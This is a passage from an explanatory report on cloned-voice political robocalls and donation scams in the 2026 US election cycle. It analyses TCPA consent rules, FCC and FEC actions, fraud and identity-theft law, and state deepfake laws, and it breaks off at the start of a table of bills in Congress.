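The source of a fake Talarico is also easier to identify in an attack advertisement than on the phone. The sponsor usually has to name itself, and viewers know that the advertisement comes from his opponents. A fraudulent appeal for money instead uses the cloned voice to attract the candidate's own supporters. None of the 2026 advertisements described here used the cloned voice to ask for donations.

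### The search for a cloned-voice robocall in 2026

There appears to be no public report of a robocall in the 2026 election cycle that used a candidate's cloned voice. An Associated Press article of 7 October 2026 gives indirect evidence of this. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) covered a request to allow more such calls, including some with AI voices, and took its example of the danger from New Hampshire in 2024. Anna Gomez, an FCC commissioner who opposed the request, mentioned AI fakes from the 2026 campaign, but these were false statements attributed to candidates, not phone calls. She would have had good reason to cite a new cloned robocall if she had known of one.

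This is still weak evidence of absence. The article appeared almost four weeks before the vote, and New Hampshire's call went out only two days before the polls opened. A call confined to one state legislative district, as Idaho's was, might never reach the national press.

Swenson's other example shows that a deceptive robocall does not need AI. In 2020, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman reached more people than Kramer did without copying any politician's voice. Their calls falsely warned tens of thousands of people in majority-Black areas that voting by mail could lead to arrest and debt collection. The two men faced criminal charges and a fine of about $5.1 million under the TCPA.

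### How the incidents compare with the October 2026 warning

The table compares the earlier incidents with the fraud the FBI described. "No measured effect" means nobody has published a reliable estimate, not that the effect was zero.

| Incident | Voice | Purpose | Channel | Target | Evidence of harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, February 2023 | Paul Vallas | Damage his reputation | Twitter | City voters | Thousands heard it; no measured effect | Post removed; maker unknown |
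| Iowa, July 2023 | Donald Trump | Turn Republicans against him | Advertisement | Primary voters | No measured effect | No known penalty |
| New Hampshire, January 2024 | Joe Biden | Discourage voting | Robocall | Likely Democratic voters | Cost of correcting it; no measured effect on turnout | Fine, settlements, acquittal, civil judgment |
| Idaho, May 2024 | Chuck Winder | Influence a primary | Robocall | Voters in one district | No measured effect | No known penalty |
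| Harris parody, July 2024 | Kamala Harris | Mockery | Social media | General public | Over 100 million views; no measured effect | Dispute over California's laws |
| Wiles impersonation, 2025 | Susie Wiles | Information and money | Texts and calls | Politicians and executives | No confirmed loss made public | Federal investigation |
| Rubio impersonation, June 2025 | Marco Rubio | Information or account access | Signal | Five senior officials | Attempts reportedly failed | State Department warning |
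| Campaign advertisements, 2026 | Talarico, Cooke, Ossoff and others | Damage their reputations | Television and online video | Voters | No measured effect | Legal threats in some cases |
| FBI warning, October 2026 | Unnamed candidates | Money and personal data | Not specified for the clones | Donors and voters | None published | No case named |

The clones made for elections aimed at votes or reputations, so they had to reach many people. That also made them easy to expose. If $q$ is the chance that any one recipient reports it and $n$ is the number of recipients, the chance of at least one report is

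$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If one recipient in a thousand complained, a campaign the size of New Hampshire's would go unreported less than once in 10,000 times. The chance of a report would be about 18% for a scammer who called 200 people and 5% for one who called 50. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, and the calculation assumes that recipients decide independently, when one news story can prompt many complaints. But a small operation is less likely to become a news story, so this also makes it less likely to be reported.

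The person whose voice was copied can also expose a fake, but not if it was used in a private call that nobody mentions. Vallas, Winder and Cooke could all hear the false recordings and deny them in public. In New Hampshire, the callers gave out the phone number of a woman who had good reason to complain.

The 2025 impersonations are the closest match to the October warning, because they used private channels and sought something of value. But the impostors targeted powerful people, and at least one request was for information that only such people would have. A donation fraud would have to find many more victims and take much less from each, unless the scammer went after wealthy donors one at a time. That would closely resemble the Wiles case, with a candidate's voice in place of hers.

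Fraud leaves a payment record, unlike a false political message. Kramer's recipients sent him no money, so investigators had to trace the calls. When a donor pays a scammer, police can use bank or card records to trace the money to whoever received it, provided the donor discovers the fraud and reports it.

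## What phone rules do about AI voices

The FCC fined Steve Kramer for displaying a false number, not for the cloned voice. The federal law on the voice itself is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA). It requires callers to have the recipient's permission before they use an artificial or recorded voice, whoever the voice belongs to and whatever the message is, but it does not forbid imitating a candidate.

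### When a caller needs consent

The TCPA covers any call that uses "an artificial or prerecorded voice". A prerecorded voice can be genuine, so the law also applies to robocalls like Tunstall's, which played real clips of Donald Trump. An artificial voice is one that a machine produces, even if it does so during the call.

According to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), a draft order from September, anyone who makes such calls to a home or mobile number needs the recipient's prior express consent, except in an emergency or where an exemption applies. For political calls, the exemption depends on the type of phone. The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026) reports that the FCC has exempted noncommercial recorded calls to home landlines since 1992. The FCC has no such exemption for cellphones.

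| Political call with an AI or recorded voice | To a cellphone | To a home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Prior consent | Required | Not required |
| Number of calls | No fixed limit once the person has consented | Three per caller in any 30 days |
| Identification | Name of the responsible caller at the start, and a phone number | The same |
| Automated way to opt out during the call | Not required | Required |

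The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has asked the FCC to correct the oddity in the last row. Callers must offer an automated opt-out in telemarketing calls and calls that rely on the landline exemption, but not in every recorded call.

Because of the landline exemption, the TCPA would not have required anyone's consent to the fake Biden message if Kramer had called only landlines, used his own number, named himself at the start and offered an opt-out. Most American adults live in homes without a landline, but older people are more likely to have kept one.

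Consent to a political call does not have to be in writing. The FCC has long held that people who give a caller their number agree to be called on it unless they say otherwise. A supporter who typed a mobile number into a donation form two years ago may have consented to recorded calls from that campaign. Few people remember every such form, so an unexpected recording on a cellphone is not clear evidence of a scam.

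People can also withdraw consent, and a 2024 rule lets them do so by any reasonable method, as the law firm Kelley Drye (2026) explains. One part of the rule would make a caller stop all its robocalls after a single request, but in January the FCC (2026) postponed that part until 31 January 2027. In the September draft, FCC staff proposed to drop it for "informational" robocalls and to let callers accept opt-outs only by a method they choose. The draft defines these robocalls as ones with no advertising or telemarketing, which seems to include most campaign calls.

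Recipients can sue over unlawful calls for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law. They can also bring a class action, so 10,000 unlawful calls could cost a campaign between $5 million and $15 million. The Institute for Free Speech (IFS, 2025) complained to the FCC that these sums encourage nuisance suits and give political opponents a way to punish each other. It argued that the cost of defending even a weak case discourages lawful speech. This is a real drawback, but the risk of large damages is also what makes lawful campaigns take the rule seriously.

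### The 2024 ruling on AI voices

On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the TCPA. It reasoned that cloning software artificially simulates a human voice. The ruling interprets the law's 1991 wording and created no new offence or penalty.

The ruling changed little for robocalls like Kramer's, because a recording of a cloned voice already counted as prerecorded. It matters more for AI agents, because without it a campaign could have argued that it had recorded nothing and that its agent was equivalent to a live caller.

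The table applies the law to harder cases. It assumes that the caller works through a list of voters' cellphone numbers.

| Who or what the voter hears | Consent needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine recording of the candidate | Yes | Prerecorded |
| Recording of a cloned voice | Yes | Prerecorded and artificial |
| AI agent that holds a conversation | Yes | Artificial, under the 2024 ruling |
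| Person who answers by playing recorded clips | Yes | FCC staff ruled in 2020 that the clips are prerecorded |
| Person who speaks live through voice conversion | Probably | The voice is arguably artificial |
| Human impressionist who speaks live | No | Neither artificial nor prerecorded |

Voice conversion is the hardest case because a person chooses every word but software produces the sound. The FCC's reasoning seems to cover it, since the software simulates the voice of someone who is not speaking. Congress also listed "artificial" separately from "prerecorded" in the law, so a voice can presumably be artificial without being a recording.

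A reasonable counterargument is that Congress was worried about machines that could call huge numbers of people and could not respond to them, whereas voice conversion still needs a human on every call. Also, if any computer processing made a voice artificial, nearly every mobile call would qualify, because phones compress speech into numbers and rebuild it at the other end. Courts would need to draw a line, and a sensible test would be whether the software makes the caller sound like a different person. Call-centre software that only softens an accent would still be a borderline case.

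The TCPA's other main restriction, on calls made with an autodialer, is narrow. The Supreme Court held in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator, and IFS points out that calling numbers from a stored database does not count. An impostor who used voice conversion to call a list of donors would therefore need their consent only if the converted voice counted as artificial.

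A court could also disagree with the FCC's entire ruling. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that federal district courts do not have to accept the agency's interpretation of the TCPA. The FCC's ruling is still persuasive, and it is hard to argue that a synthetic copy of a voice is not artificial. But a defendant who used voice conversion would have some basis to argue otherwise, and courts in different parts of the country may disagree.

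### Proposals to make callers and advertisers disclose AI

Someone who has consented to calls from a campaign may still not know that the candidate's voice is synthetic. In August 2024 the FCC (2024) proposed requiring callers to ask specifically for consent to AI calls and to say at the start of each such call that it uses an AI-generated voice. It also proposed to protect people with disabilities who speak through AI voices from liability under the TCPA, and asked about technology that could alert people to unwanted AI calls.

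The proposal covered all AI robocalls and automated texts, not just political ones. Bloomberg Law's *Political Consultants Fight FCC Move to Restrict AI Robocalls* (2024) reported that Consumer Reports and AARP, which represents older Americans, supported it. AARP argued that a disclosure would make people more alert to possible fraud.

The AAPC (2024), the trade body for political consultants, objected that a disclaimer would take valuable time at the start of a call and invite more lawsuits. It warned that campaigns with little money might have to give up AI altogether. The objection about time has some merit, since a five-second notice would take a sixth of a thirty-second message. But listeners decide in the first seconds whether to trust the voice, so a notice at the end would be much less useful.

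AARP's argument is weaker for fraud than for lawful calls. Scammers will leave the notice out, and people used to hearing it may take its absence as a sign that a voice is real.

Akin Gump's *FCC Continues Focus on AI, Targeting Robocalls and Political Advertisements* (2024) describes a separate proposal the FCC had made that summer about political advertisements on television and radio. National Law Review noted that the agency wanted sponsors' use of AI disclosed, not banned. Even if the FCC had adopted the rule, it would not have covered videos posted online, such as the Harris parody.

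The Federal Election Commission argued that the FCC had no authority to require the disclosures in this proposal, according to Axios (2024). Brendan Carr, then the senior Republican on the FCC, agreed. Communications Daily's *Carr and Former FEC Chair Question FCC Authority on AI Political Ads* (2024) reported that Chris Lewis of the advocacy group Public Knowledge disagreed with Carr and said the two agencies' rules would complement each other.

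Carr became the FCC's chairman in January 2025, which made the advertising rule unlikely. There appears to be no public record that the agency had adopted either proposal by December 2026.

Some states have acted in the meantime. A Louisiana law in force since August 2026 requires AI calls in a public figure's voice to disclose the use of AI at the start, according to Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026), an explainer that checked the statutes. Tennessee and Vermont require notices at the start and end of some AI-generated campaign audio, but it is unclear whether their laws apply to calls, which they do not mention.

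### The Club for Growth petition

On 31 August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group that campaigns for lower taxes and was spending millions of dollars on the midterms, petitioned the FCC to drop its prior-consent requirement for political calls to cellphones that use artificial or recorded voices. The request expressly included AI-generated voices and would have applied to political callers in general, including the group's opponents.

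The FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Petition for Expedited Waiver* (2026) opened the petition for public comment on 4 September. Comments were due on 5 October and replies on 19 October, fifteen days before the midterm election.

The group offered to accept the conditions that already apply to landlines. Each caller could ring a number three times in 30 days, and would have to offer an automated opt-out and keep a do-not-call list. The calls would also have to be free for the recipient, a condition Congress set for any cellphone exemption.

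The Club for Growth argued that this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and pollsters reach more people. It also argued that the current rules suppress political speech. In a comment that Swenson reported, its president, David McIntosh, asked the FCC to treat political speech the way it already treats calls about package deliveries, bank accounts and doctor's appointments.

McIntosh's comparison doesn't account for how limited those exemptions are. The FCC's exemption for banks covers four purposes, all related to fraud, data security or pending money transfers. Banks can use it only to call numbers that customers gave them, though the September draft would loosen this condition. These calls go to customers with money at stake, whereas a voter on a purchased list may have no connection with the caller.

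The free speech argument is stronger. If the FCC lets couriers but not candidates use recorded voices, it is treating calls differently because of their subject, which courts usually distrust. The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), when the law exempted calls to collect government debts. The Court found that this exemption violated the First Amendment, but it struck down only the exemption and kept the ban on political robocalls to cellphones. By the same logic, a court that objected to the delivery exemption could remove it without exempting political calls.

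The other benefits are plausible but modest. Voice cloning can already reproduce a candidate's voice in dozens of languages, and campaigns may send these messages to voters who consent. Pollsters could dial more cellphones, but reaching more people would not by itself make a poll more accurate if the people willing to talk to a machine differ from everyone else.

Commissioner Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, urged the agency not to allow new AI political robocalls. She warned of "chaos so close to Election Day" if groups with undisclosed donors could flood phones with AI calls, according to Reuters' *US agency considers allowing new AI political robocalls before election* (2026). Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, raised a similar objection about unwanted and deceptive calls.

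Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, acknowledged that some state and federal laws against deception and voter intimidation would still apply. But Harper told Swenson that a waiver could weaken a major deterrent and that campaigns would use the technology to deceive voters. People also might not know how an AI agent was collecting or reusing what they told it. Mekela Panditharatne of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said an agent could make false promises about a candidate.

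Rouzer (2026), in *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, set out the National Consumer Law Center's objections to the proposed limits. The cap of three calls a month applies to each caller, and an election has many callers. Ten groups could make 30 calls a month to the same voter. Callers would also have ten days to act on a request to stop, so a voter who opted out on 25 October might keep getting calls until after the polls closed.

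The Club for Growth replied that the calls it had in mind are not robocalls, according to The Dispute Index. It may have been thinking of AI agents that converse with voters. But the FCC's definition of a robocall includes any call with an artificial or prerecorded voice, and the petition asked for permission to use both kinds of voice.

The FCC did not act before the deadline for replies. Token Runner reports that a spokesperson told Reuters on 19 October that the agency had "zero plans" to act on the petition. EconoTimes' *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes* (2026) describes a similar statement to Al Jazeera, in which a spokesperson called the request for comments routine. Token Runner found no order in the FCC's files on 28 October, six days before the vote, and there appears to be no public report of one since.

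The consent rule therefore seems to have stayed in force through the election. The FCC had no plans to act on the Club for Growth's petition, but it had not refused it. Unless the group withdraws the petition, the FCC could still grant it before the 2028 campaign.

### How phone companies authenticate a number

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to decide whether a caller is using a false number, because consent and disclosure don't help them do this. Congress required the system in a 2019 law, and the largest companies had to adopt it by the end of June 2021.

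The company that puts a call onto the network (the originating carrier) gives it one of three ratings, called attestations, based on how confident the company is that the caller is allowed to use the displayed number.

| Level | What the originating carrier vouches for |
|---|---|
| A, full | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use the number |
| B, partial | It knows the customer but not whether the customer may use the number |
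| C, gateway | Only where the call entered its network, for example from abroad |

The carrier then creates a short digital record containing the two phone numbers, the time and the level. It signs the record with a secret key and sends it with the call. The recipient's carrier uses a matching public certificate to check that the signature is valid and nobody has changed the record on the way. It can use the result to label or block the call, and some phones show a tick or the word "verified" for calls that pass.

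The signature travels only over internet-based networks. Some parts of the American phone system still use older equipment that cannot carry it, so a call that crosses one of them loses its signature. The recipient's carrier then cannot tell whether the originating carrier signed the call, and it cannot safely block every unsigned call because many are legitimate.

The system also relies on the originating carrier to choose the right level. A valid signature proves which carrier vouched for the call, but that carrier may have been careless or dishonest. Lingo gave fake Biden calls the highest level even though they displayed Kathy Sullivan's number. Authentication did harm in that case, because a high rating makes other companies less likely to treat a call as suspicious.

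Even a correct signature does not verify the caller's voice. A scammer can rent a number under a company name and receive level A for calls from it, because the scammer has the right to use that number. If the scammer then speaks in a senator's cloned voice, the recipient's phone may still show the call as verified, and a voter could easily believe the senator is really calling.

Caller ID authentication makes it harder to spoof a trusted number, as Kramer did with Sullivan's. The signature also immediately identifies the originating carrier, which gives investigators a starting point when they trace a call.

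### What these rules do against criminals

Someone who is already committing fraud is unlikely to ask for consent. The invented call-centre example shows why the damages deter some callers and not others. AI agents with a cloned voice made a profit of $8,500 on 10,000 calls, or $0.85 a call. If $p$ is the chance that the caller has to pay $500 in damages for any one call, breaking the law loses money when

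$$p \times \$500 > \$0.85$$

This is true if the caller expects to pay for more than about one call in 590. A registered PAC with a bank account and a named treasurer could easily face that risk, since one class action could cover every call. A criminal abroad who uses a false name may expect to pay nothing, in which case no amount of damages would deter them.

The consent rule can still help indirectly, by keeping lawful AI calls rare. In the earlier example with 500 approved clones, 9% of a perfect detector's alarms were for scams. If a waiver raised the number of approved clones to 5,000, only 1% would be. Voters would also have less reason to be suspicious of a synthetic voice if real candidates called with them more often.

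Regulators also have more power over phone companies than over scammers. A carrier cannot easily disappear, and it needs the FCC's permission to operate and connections to other carriers. Carriers must register in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database and describe how they prevent illegal robocalls. Other companies may not accept calls directly from an unlisted carrier, so removal can cut a carrier off from the American network. The FCC removed thousands of entries in the year to January 2026, according to Mondaq (2026).

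That number is a sign of active enforcement, but it does not show how many of the carriers had handled fraudulent calls. Some may have lost their entries for faulty paperwork, and a dishonest operator can try to register again under another name. Still, mass robocalls depend on a carrier that will accept thousands of calls in a short time, and pressure on carriers makes one harder to find.

It does much less against an impostor who calls 50 donors from an ordinary mobile account, because that few calls would not stand out in a carrier's records. Marco Rubio's impersonator sent cloned voice messages through Signal, and messages sent through such apps never pass through the carriers' authentication system.

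## What the law says about impersonating a candidate to raise money

A scammer who asks for donations in a senator's cloned voice can face the same federal fraud charges as one who hires a mimic or forges a letter, whether the message arrives by robocall or through an app such as Signal. Election law also specifically bans posing as a candidate to raise money. The debate about new AI rules has mostly concerned attack advertisements that fake an opponent's words.

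### Wire fraud and identity theft

Wire fraud means using electronic communications in a scheme to cheat people out of money or property. It carries up to 20 years in prison.

| What prosecutors must prove | How it applies to a cloned-voice donation call |
|---|---|
| A scheme to get money or property by deception | The caller asks for a donation that the candidate will never receive |
| A false statement that would matter to the victim | The candidate is not speaking and has not approved the appeal |
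| Intent to defraud | The caller knows this and plans to keep the money |
| A communication across a state or national border | The call, a text message or the card payment |

The scheme doesn't have to succeed to be a crime, so a recording of a call that the recipient ignored could support a criminal charge, though not a private lawsuit for fraud.

The law is less certain when a call collects only personal data, because courts could disagree about whether a birth date or Social Security number counts as the victim's property. A real PAC that uses an unapproved clone but spends the donations on helping the candidate is also a hard case. The Supreme Court made cases like this easier to prosecute in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), which held that someone who obtains money through an important lie can be guilty of wire fraud without intending to cause a financial loss. Prosecutors would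 still have to show that it mattered to donors whether the candidate was really speaking.

The main federal identity theft law, 18 U.S.C. 1028, makes it a crime to knowingly use another person's "means of identification" without lawful authority in connection with another crime. A name is enough, so a caller who says "this is Senator Smith" has probably used one. The law also lists unique biometric data, including a "voice print", which might matter if a message never gives a name. Steve Kramer's lawyers said the fake Biden call never gave one. But a voice print usually means measurements that identify a speaker, and a court would have to decide whether a synthetic imitation qualifies.

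The same law covers anyone who collects voters' data to commit fraud with it, so it applies to most of the cases that the wire fraud statute may not cover.

A related offence, aggravated identity theft, adds two years to a sentence for wire fraud. In *Dubin v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court limited it to cases in which the misuse of an identity is central to the crime. A cloned-voice appeal fits that description well because the lie is about who is asking for money.

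Someone who impersonates a current member of Congress may also break the law against posing as a federal officer. In *Lamar v. United States* (1916), the Supreme Court applied an earlier version of that law to a man who had impersonated a congressman by telephone. The law would not cover impersonating a challenger who holds no federal office.

### The ban on posing as a candidate

52 U.S.C. 30124, *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021), specifically bans impersonating a candidate to raise money. Its first part covers only federal candidates and their employees or agents, and bars them from falsely claiming to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. Its second part, which Congress added in 2002, bars anyone from fraudulently claiming to speak or act for a candidate or party in order to solicit contributions or donations.

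A case under the second part requires proof that someone falsely claimed to be or represent the candidate or party, asked for political money, and intended to deceive. The ban protects political parties and candidates for federal office, so it would not cover a cloned voice of someone running for governor unless the caller also claimed to represent a party. It also would not apply to a false voter registration notice that asks only for data.

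In *FEC v. Novacek* (2010), a federal court in Texas applied the ban to a scam PAC, the Republican Victory Committee, which had raised nearly $50,000. The court held its founder liable for claiming that the committee officially represented the Republican Party. According to earlier statements by FEC commissioners, included in Public Citizen's *Second Submission* (2023), a petition to the FEC, the founder admitted knowing that donors were confused, because they asked about George W. Bush's 2004 campaign or made out cheques to it or the party. The court asked whether the appeal was "reasonably calculated to deceive persons of ordinary prudence", which does not require proof of what each donor believed.

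The FEC has also applied the ban to copies of a candidate's website. In several cases involving imitations of John Kerry's 2004 presidential campaign, it found reason to believe the operators had broken the law because their websites or emails falsely stated that Kerry's committee had paid for them.

An accurate notice of who paid for an appeal usually counts against a finding of fraud. Lee Goodman, then a commissioner, argued in 2018 that such a notice creates a strong presumption that nobody misrepresented anything, but that an explicit lie in the message can outweigh it. By this test, a PAC that had a cloned senator say "I need your help" could not easily defend itself by pointing to a hurried notice at the end, while one that played a real clip and then asked for money in its own name would have a better defence. Using clones instead of real clips could therefore make Tunstall's kind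 of scam more persuasive but also easier to prosecute under this law.

The ban covers lies about who is asking for money, but not lies about how they will spend it. The FEC has unanimously asked Congress to close this gap. In 2021, two commissioners relied on the distinction when they voted against pursuing a man whose PAC had used the names of Donald Trump and Congressman Bill Huizenga on social media. The PAC had raised $432.47, some of which the man spent on parking, restaurants and iTunes. The commissioners accepted that he had apparently misused donors' money, but not that he had posed as the candidates' representative. General fraud law can still apply to such conduct.

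The FEC enforces the ban through civil cases and penalties, and the Justice Department can prosecute people who break it knowingly and willfully.

### The FEC's decision not to write an AI rule

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked the FEC in 2023 to state in its regulations that the law covers deliberately deceptive AI content. The commissioners split 3–3 in June on whether to invite public comment. The group asked again in July, and this time the FEC received more than 2,000 comments.

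On 19 September 2024 the FEC declined to write the rule. According to AAPC's *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (2024), the commissioners voted 5–1 to approve the refusal and a statement interpreting the existing law. That statement, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), describes the ban as "technology neutral", meaning that someone can break it with AI, a forged signature, an altered document or any other means. The statement is guidance and does not bind the FEC or the public.

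Public Citizen based its argument on the first part of the ban, which applies to candidates. It argued that a candidate who releases a fake recording of an opponent is fraudulently speaking "for" that opponent, because the audience hears words the opponent never said. The group would have exempted parody and fakes with a prominent AI label, since neither deceives anyone.

Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, answered in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* that the law is about the source of a message, not the truth of its contents. He cited a Republican congressional campaign that sent a letter in 2000 attacking its Democratic opponent on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats. The FEC found reason to believe that this broke the law because the letter hid who had sent it. An advertisement that contains an invented quotation but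 names its real sponsor does not hide its source. Cooksey compared such an advertisement to defamation, which state courts handle.

His reading is more convincing when an advertisement clearly identifies its sponsor. Public Citizen has a better case when a campaign posts a recording anonymously, because listeners hear only the candidate's voice and have no sign that an opponent posted it.

Cooksey also argued that the FEC lacked technical expertise, that a rule could restrict protected political speech, and that the dangers were mostly theoretical. He wrote that people could still distinguish much AI content from the real thing, but in 2025 British listeners judged voice clones to be human almost as often as real voices. He also partly trusted watermarks and voluntary safeguards, which do not restrict someone who runs a downloaded model.

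Ellen Weintraub, a Democrat, supported the petition. She argued that the FEC could have written a rule before the November 2024 election if it had moved faster, according to The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* (2024). She wanted it to settle practical questions such as what a disclaimer achieves and whether a fake must be deliberately deceptive. Common Dreams' *'Spineless': Democracy Watchdog Condemns FEC Refusal to Act on Election Deepfakes* reports that Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, called the outcome "compromised" rather than a compromise.

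The other two Democrats helped write the interpretation. In *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024) called it a small piece of the puzzle and hoped Congress would do more. They doubted that a rogue actor would obey a disclaimer requirement the way a candidate's campaign would.

The rule Public Citizen proposed would have changed little for donation scams. It would have amended the regulation on candidates and their agents, but the ban on fraudulent fundraising already applied to everyone. Neither side disputed that the ban would cover a scammer who used a cloned voice to raise money.

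### A commission without enough members

The FEC could not enforce the ban at any point during the 2026 campaign. It has six seats and needs four commissioners to act, but a resignation on 30 April 2025 reduced it to three. Another commissioner left that October, according to the LobbyComply Blog (2026), and only Lindenbaum and Broussard remained.

Without four members, the FEC could not investigate suspected offenders, issue fines, write rules or give formal legal guidance (NOTUS, *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, 2026). Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. A Senate committee did not approve them until 1 December, four weeks after the election (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). By then the agency had a backlog of more than 300 cases, nearly a third of which were approaching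 the five-year deadline for enforcement.

If the full Senate confirms both nominees, the FEC will have two Democrats and two Republicans. Every decision needs four votes, so all four will have to agree. They would still have until 2031 to act on a scam from the 2026 campaign, although they would also have a backlog of other cases to handle.

The ban stayed in force, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the FEC's loss of a quorum does not affect the Justice Department's criminal enforcement. The loss therefore mattered most in cases too small or too doubtful for a prosecutor to pursue.

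Campaign finance law also lets people who file complaints sue the FEC if it fails to act. If the agency then ignores a court order to act, they can sue the alleged offender directly. Senate Majority PAC, a Democratic super PAC, sued over such a delay in 2026, and the FEC told the court that it had no quorum. A candidate whose voice was cloned by a scammer could try the same process, but would first have to identify whom to sue.

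### The FTC's rule on impersonation

A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned the impersonation of government bodies, businesses and their officials since April 2024. Deceiving consumers was already illegal, but a 2021 Supreme Court decision had made it harder for the agency to recover consumers' money. The rule lets the FTC seek refunds more quickly and ask for civil penalties (Federal Register, 2024).

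The FTC (2026) reports that by mid-2026 it had brought a dozen cases and obtained more than $70 million for consumers. That sum, from over two years of enforcement, is about 2% of the $3.5 billion Americans reported losing to impostors in 2025. The cases the FTC lists involve matters such as tax debts, health insurance and debt relief. All the named defendants are businesses, and none of the cases concerns a political campaign.

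It is unclear whether the rule protects campaigns. IAM's *U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Issues Final Rule on Business Impersonation* reports that a "business" means a corporation, partnership, association or other entity that provides goods or services, including a non-profit. The table shows how this definition applies to the election scams.

| Whom the scammer poses as | Does the rule apply? |
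|---|---|
| A state election office | Yes, as a government body |
| A campaign's online shop | Probably, because it sells goods |
| A sitting senator who asks for donations | Arguably, as a government officer |
| A campaign committee that asks for donations | Unclear |
| A challenger who holds no public office | Probably not, if the scammer claims only to be that person |

A campaign committee is an association and often sells hats and shirts, so the FTC could argue that its rule covers impersonating one. A defendant would reply that donors are supporting a candidate, not buying anything, and that the FTC regulates commerce, not politics. Impersonating a senator raises a similar problem, because senators ask for donations as candidates, not as part of their official duties. The rule best fits fake registration notices and fake shops, where a cloned candidate's voice is least useful.

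In February 2024, the FTC proposed also protecting individuals from impersonation, partly because of AI deepfakes. This would cover a challenger. The proposal would also make some companies liable for supplying the means of impersonation, so it might reach a voice-cloning service as well as the scammer.

On 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration, the FTC held a hearing on its proposal to ban impersonating individuals. Crowell & Moring's *How FTC Consumer Protection May Fare Under Reg Freeze* reported that it was then unclear whether the new leadership would keep the proposal. In January 2026 the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, Christopher Mufarrige, said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among its planned rules, according to National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026). This remark does not quite rule out the proposal,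 because a ban on impersonating individuals need not mention AI. CyberScoop's *The FTC's AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026) later reported that the agency was looking for ways to block voice-clone scams. There appears to be no public record of the FTC adopting the proposal by December 2026.

### State laws on election deepfakes

About 31 states regulate political deepfakes, and at least 28 of them require a disclosure, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures that Walker reported in October 2026. Some states also ban certain deepfakes in the weeks before an election.

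Most of these laws are a poor fit for private fraud calls. Minnesota's covers sound recordings but requires an intent to harm a candidate or influence an election, which a scammer seeking a donor's $60 may not have. The Texas law, as written in 2019, covers only video. A disclosure requirement such as Louisiana's can apply to the call, but scammers will ignore it. States can still prosecute them under ordinary theft, fraud and identity theft laws.

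Courts have also limited what states can do about deceptive political speech. Christopher Kohls, who made the Kamala Harris parody, challenged two California laws from 2024. One allowed lawsuits over deceptive election content, and the other required large online platforms to remove or label it. In October 2024, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the first law but left in place a requirement that audio-only fakes include a spoken notice. In August 2025, he ruled that the first law violated the First Amendment and that the second conflicted with a federal law protecting platforms from liability for what users post.

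Kohls and a state legislator challenged Minnesota's law, which carries criminal penalties. A federal judge refused to suspend it in January 2025, and an appeals court upheld that decision later that year. The courts found that Kohls's labelled parodies did not put him at risk of prosecution and that the legislator had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. They did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The social media company X challenged the law separately in April 2025.

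These rulings pose little threat to fraud cases. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect fundraisers who deliberately mislead donors about where their money will go. A state would not need a deepfake law to prosecute someone for a false donation appeal, so it would avoid most of the free speech problems that California faced.

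The federal government has also tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to halt enforcement of many of them for ten years, but that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the halt from the bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force still has to win its cases. Even a broad override would probably not affect fraud law, because the House version exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology.

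### Candidates' legal threats in 2026

In the 2026 campaign, candidates used these laws, or the threat of a lawsuit, against opponents' advertisements. Rebecca Cooke's lawyers sent Representative Derrick Van Orden a cease-and-desist letter, and he replied with an AI video of a duck shouting "cease and desist".

In Texas, Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against her Republican opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, over a campaign video that showed an AI version of her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas". The state's ban covers the 30 days before an election, and Goodwin argued that the 30 days should be counted back from the start of early voting. Patrick's campaign called the video an obvious parody and later removed it. In North Carolina, Jessica Bichler sent a similar demand to her opponent, state senator Michael Lee, although the state has no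 law against AI in campaign advertisements.

In all three disputes, the target knew whom to accuse, but it was unclear whether the advertisement broke any law. With a cloned-voice donation scam, it would usually be clear that the scam was illegal but not who was behind it.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several laws on AI copies of voices. The Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act of 2023 would have banned some deceptive AI audio that impersonates a candidate, but it expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Members reintroduced two other bills in 2025 and introduced a new one that November.

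| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on a cloned-voice donation scam |
|---|---|---|
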